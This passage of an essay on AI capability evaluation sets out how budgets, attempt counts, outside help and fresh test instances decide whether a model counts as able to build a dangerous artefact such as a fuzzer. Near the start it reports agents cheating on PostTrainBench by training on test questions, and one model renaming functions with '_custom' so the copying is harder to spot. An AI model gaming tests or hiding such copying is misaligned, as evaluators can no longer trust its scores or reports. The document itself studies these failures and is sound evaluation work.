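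*BAITBENCH* (2026) removed one of these limits in practice. It reran PostTrainBench, the test in which agents train small language models, without the four rules that forbid specific cheats such as training on the test questions. The agents had less training time than in the original experiments but scored far higher, and they cheated in four out of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the result matches the prediction in the table, since training on the test questions lets a model memorise the answers.

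Stating the rules doesn't fully restore the limit. Rank and colleagues report that in the original experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Testing on problems written after the run would make such copying useless.

### Which limits are independent?

Some of the limits overlap, so a reviewer may not need to state all of them separately.

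A building budget already caps the number of attempts if each attempt costs money. For example, a $200 budget allows at most 100 attempts at $2 each. A separate cap is useful only when attempts are almost free or something other than cost restricts them, such as a bank locking an account after three wrong passwords.

Neither the building budget nor the running budget is enough alone, because a coder can move a blind search from one to the other. A single limit on their total would rule out the search in either place, as long as the reviewer says how many instances the artefact has to handle. But it wouldn't control speed, so a chess program that spends an hour on one move and a second on each of the others could stay within the total and still lose on time.

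Neither budget replaces the limit on outside help, since copying uses little of either. But a good hint can help about as much as a much larger budget, so a reviewer should consider outside help and budgets together.

The instances must be new even when nobody gives the model the answers. The model may have seen the answers during its original training, which doesn't count as outside help, and could use them to fill in the answer table. Published tests are especially vulnerable to this.

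Long answers are harder to guess, but a program can still have them stored in it. Bernstein and Lange note that Rogaway's program, which has a hash collision hardwired into it, must contain roughly as many bits as the hash function's output. If the output is much longer than the builder, the builder has no obvious way to print the program. They think this gives a sensible definition of collision resistance for outputs of around a megabyte, but not for the 512 bits of SHA-512. The answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, so its length gives no protection.

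### An invented example with numbers

The following models and figures are invented. Suppose the task is to build a fuzzer that finds flaws in web servers, and all the limits except the number of attempts are fixed. Model A builds a working fuzzer in 20% of attempts and Model B in 0.1%. The uniform sampler's chance of success per attempt is 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, the higher of the earlier figures. A perfect checker tries each fuzzer on practice servers and picks out any that work.

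The table applies the formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B | Uniform sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 2.0% | Practically 0 |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 99.995% | Practically 0 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 20 attempts, the definition separates A from B. With 10,000, it separates both from the uniform sampler but barely separates them from each other, and with unlimited attempts it is trivial.

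Now suppose each attempt costs $2 and the required build success rate for the whole batch is 90%. A budget of $40 pays for 20 attempts, so A is capable of the task and B isn't. A budget of $20,000 pays for 10,000 attempts, and both are capable. The uniform sampler is incapable at either budget.

The price of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its success rate to get the expected cost of one success. This is $2 / 0.2 = $10 for A and $2 / 0.001 = $2,000 for B. But if B were a tiny model that cost one cent per attempt, its expected cost per success would also be $10, and $40 would pay for 4,000 attempts.

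| Budget | A at $2 per attempt | B at $2 per attempt | B at 1 cent per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 98.8%: capable | 2.0%: not capable | 98.2%: capable |
| $20,000 | Practically 100%: capable | 99.995%: capable | Practically 100%: capable |

So a model that almost always fails can be as dangerous as one that often succeeds, if failures are cheap and someone can spot the successes. The uniform sampler is still no threat, because even at a millionth of a dollar per attempt, the expected cost of a success is about 10²⁴⁹⁴ dollars.

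Checking also costs money. If testing each fuzzer costs ten cents, $40 pays for 19 attempts by A, which still succeeds with a probability of 98.6%. The cheap version of B gets only 363 attempts and its chance of success falls to 30%, so B is no longer capable of the task within $40.

In practice, testers have to estimate these success rates. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI chips, divides the total cost of attempts, including failures, by the number of accepted designs. If no design is accepted, the result is undefined, and reporting it as zero would be a mistake. Suppose testers spend $600 on 300 attempts by the $2 version of B. They have a 74% chance of seeing no success, although an attacker with $20,000 would almost certainly get a working fuzzer. If the testers see no success, they should report how much they spent and shouldn't conclude that success is impossible.

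The example also assumes that B has the same chance of success on every assignment. If B succeeded in 1% of attempts for one kind of server and never for nine others, its average success rate would still be 0.1%, but even 10,000 attempts at each kind would yield a fuzzer for only one of them. *The Retry Tax* (2026) therefore distinguishes the average cost of all successes so far from the cost of the next one. Once B has handled the easy kind, the average cost may look reasonable even though further spending would not produce a fuzzer for any of the others.

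### Do real models separate?

I made A and B differ by a factor of 200, so it's no surprise that the definition can tell them apart. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested real models with nearly all the limits in place.

Each of ten models received millions of short tasks of one kind, far too many to do individually. It had ten hours and one AI chip to build something that could do them all, such as a program or a small trained model, and 5 million tokens to cover both building and running it. Each model could call itself for help but no other paid model, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the answers.

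The table compares how well some of the models did the tasks directly, on a sample of 1,000, with how well their artefacts did. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Model | Direct | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract product details | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.405 |
| Extract product details | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.154 |
| Extract product details | Claude Opus 5 | 0.483 | 0.461 |
| Judge search results | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.573 | 0.265 |
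| Judge search results | GLM 5.3 | 0.593 | 0.497 |
| Judge search results | Claude Opus 5 | 0.609 | 0.499 |

Terra and Sonnet 5 are equally good at extracting product details themselves, but Terra's artefacts are much better. Sonnet 5 used a small ready-made model for the task without training it first, which worked poorly. Across all ten models, the range of artefact scores was two to five times as wide as the range of direct scores. Testing only direct capability would have missed most of these differences.

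The artefacts can also be much cheaper than doing the task directly. Opus 5 judged 2.6 million search results for about $26, compared with an estimated $17,273 for judging them all directly.

Each model had only two runs per task, too few to estimate a build success rate. The models could also see all the questions in advance, though not the answers, so the instances weren't entirely new.

The token limit had stopped 21 of the 60 runs, eight of them before the model had delivered its answers, so Sonthalia and colleagues also repeated those 21 without a limit. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, above its direct score. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of the model's direct performance, compared with 48 before.

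So removing a limit didn't make the models equal. This is consistent with the collapse, which concerns what unlimited searching could achieve. The models still knew the official budget, and many stopped early on their own. One concluded that its file contained 49 tasks because its tool showed only the first 49 lines. An attacker can restart a model that stops too soon, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on early stopping as a limit.

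### Isn't any cut-off arbitrary?

In the invented example, Model B counts as incapable with a budget of $40 and capable with a budget of $20,000. A critic could say that the reviewer decided the answer by choosing the budget.

The exact cut-off often matters little, because it affects the result only when it is close to the point where one of the models starts to qualify. At $2 per attempt, A reaches a 90% chance of success after 11 attempts, or $22, while B needs 2,302 attempts, or $4,604. With any budget between these two figures, A is capable and B isn't. If the required chance is 50% instead, the range is from $8 to $1,386.

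A reviewer can also ask for success plotted against budget, instead of relying on one cut-off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, and plotted the average score at each budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on very hard maths problems, but raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added almost nothing on medical conversations.

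Most of these tests measure what agents get done by themselves, but the same method works for building. The curves show each run's best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, which makes sense only if someone can recognise the best answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

How testers spend the budget can also change the curve. *h1* (2026) compared different numbers of parallel proof attempts on an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At an average cost of $483, ten attempts had the highest success rate, 87.5%. But at $535, six longer attempts did better, with 94.2%. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the testers tried more than one way to use the budget.

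Someone still has to decide which part of the curve matters before judging whether a release is safe. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the high end is informative about attackers with plenty of resources, and the low end about those with few. Developers already describe some threats by the type of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make weapons of mass destruction.

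The same approach works for a building budget. It's reasonable to claim that Model B can't build the fuzzer if the threat is a teenager with $40, but the claim is false if the threat is a criminal gang with $20,000. People may disagree about which attackers to plan for, and evidence about attackers can help resolve that.

### Limits that are too tight

Limits that are too tight can also make the definition trivial, by counting every model as incapable instead of capable. With a budget of $2, each model in the invented example gets one attempt. Neither A nor B has a 90% chance of succeeding on that attempt, so both count as incapable, as does the uniform sampler. If the budget is too small to build anything, the definition covers only direct capability and no longer serves its purpose.

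This mistake is more likely in practice than leaving out the limits, because large tests are expensive and a developer may be happy with a low score. According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With fewer than 30 million, no model could complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute also estimates that the best models complete 80% of cyber tasks that take humans about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 80% of 14-hour tasks when given 50 million.

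A tight limit affects some models more than others. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right three times in a row rose by 23.6 percentage points from low to high, while GPT-5.4's results varied by less than four points. Testing only at the low budget would have made Gemini look much weaker than it is.

The AI Security Institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as its budget rises. If its performance is still improving at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on its capability. Evaluators who want to claim that the model can't do a task then need either to test it with a larger budget or to give a good reason why an attacker couldn't spend more.

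Very loose limits can reduce safety, even though they may seem cautious. Bernstein and Lange describe someone who uses a digital signature system with two adjustable key sizes and can't increase both. If they ignore the effort needed to find attacks, they increase the wrong one, reduce the other to compensate, and end up less secure. A developer who treats every coding model as capable of everything could similarly spend its safety budget on models that pose little risk.

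### A reviewer's checklist

Before accepting a claim that a model can't build something dangerous, a reviewer should ask:

- Which model and scaffold did the testers use, and when?
- What does the artefact have to do, how often, and on which new instances?
- How much time, money, compute and data could the model use, including failed attempts?
- What help did it get, and how did the testers enforce the limits on help?
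- How much time, compute and memory could the artefact use on each instance?
- How many runs did the testers make, how many succeeded, and who or what recognised success?
- Was the success rate still rising at the largest budget?
- How did a weaker model do with the same budget and help?
- Which attacker do these limits represent, and could that attacker exceed them?

For the company with the coding model and the web server, an acceptable claim might look like this, again with invented figures:

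> As of December 2026, an attacker using this model has less than a 5% chance of obtaining a program that finds an exploitable flaw in at least 2% of new web servers when it runs for up to a day on one computer per server. This assumes the attacker makes at most five runs with the model, each with 24 hours, one rented computer, $200 of tokens, publicly available tools and no expert help.

By the rule of three, 300 independent runs under the same limits with no successes would be enough to support this sentence. At $200 per run, the tokens would cost up to $60,000.
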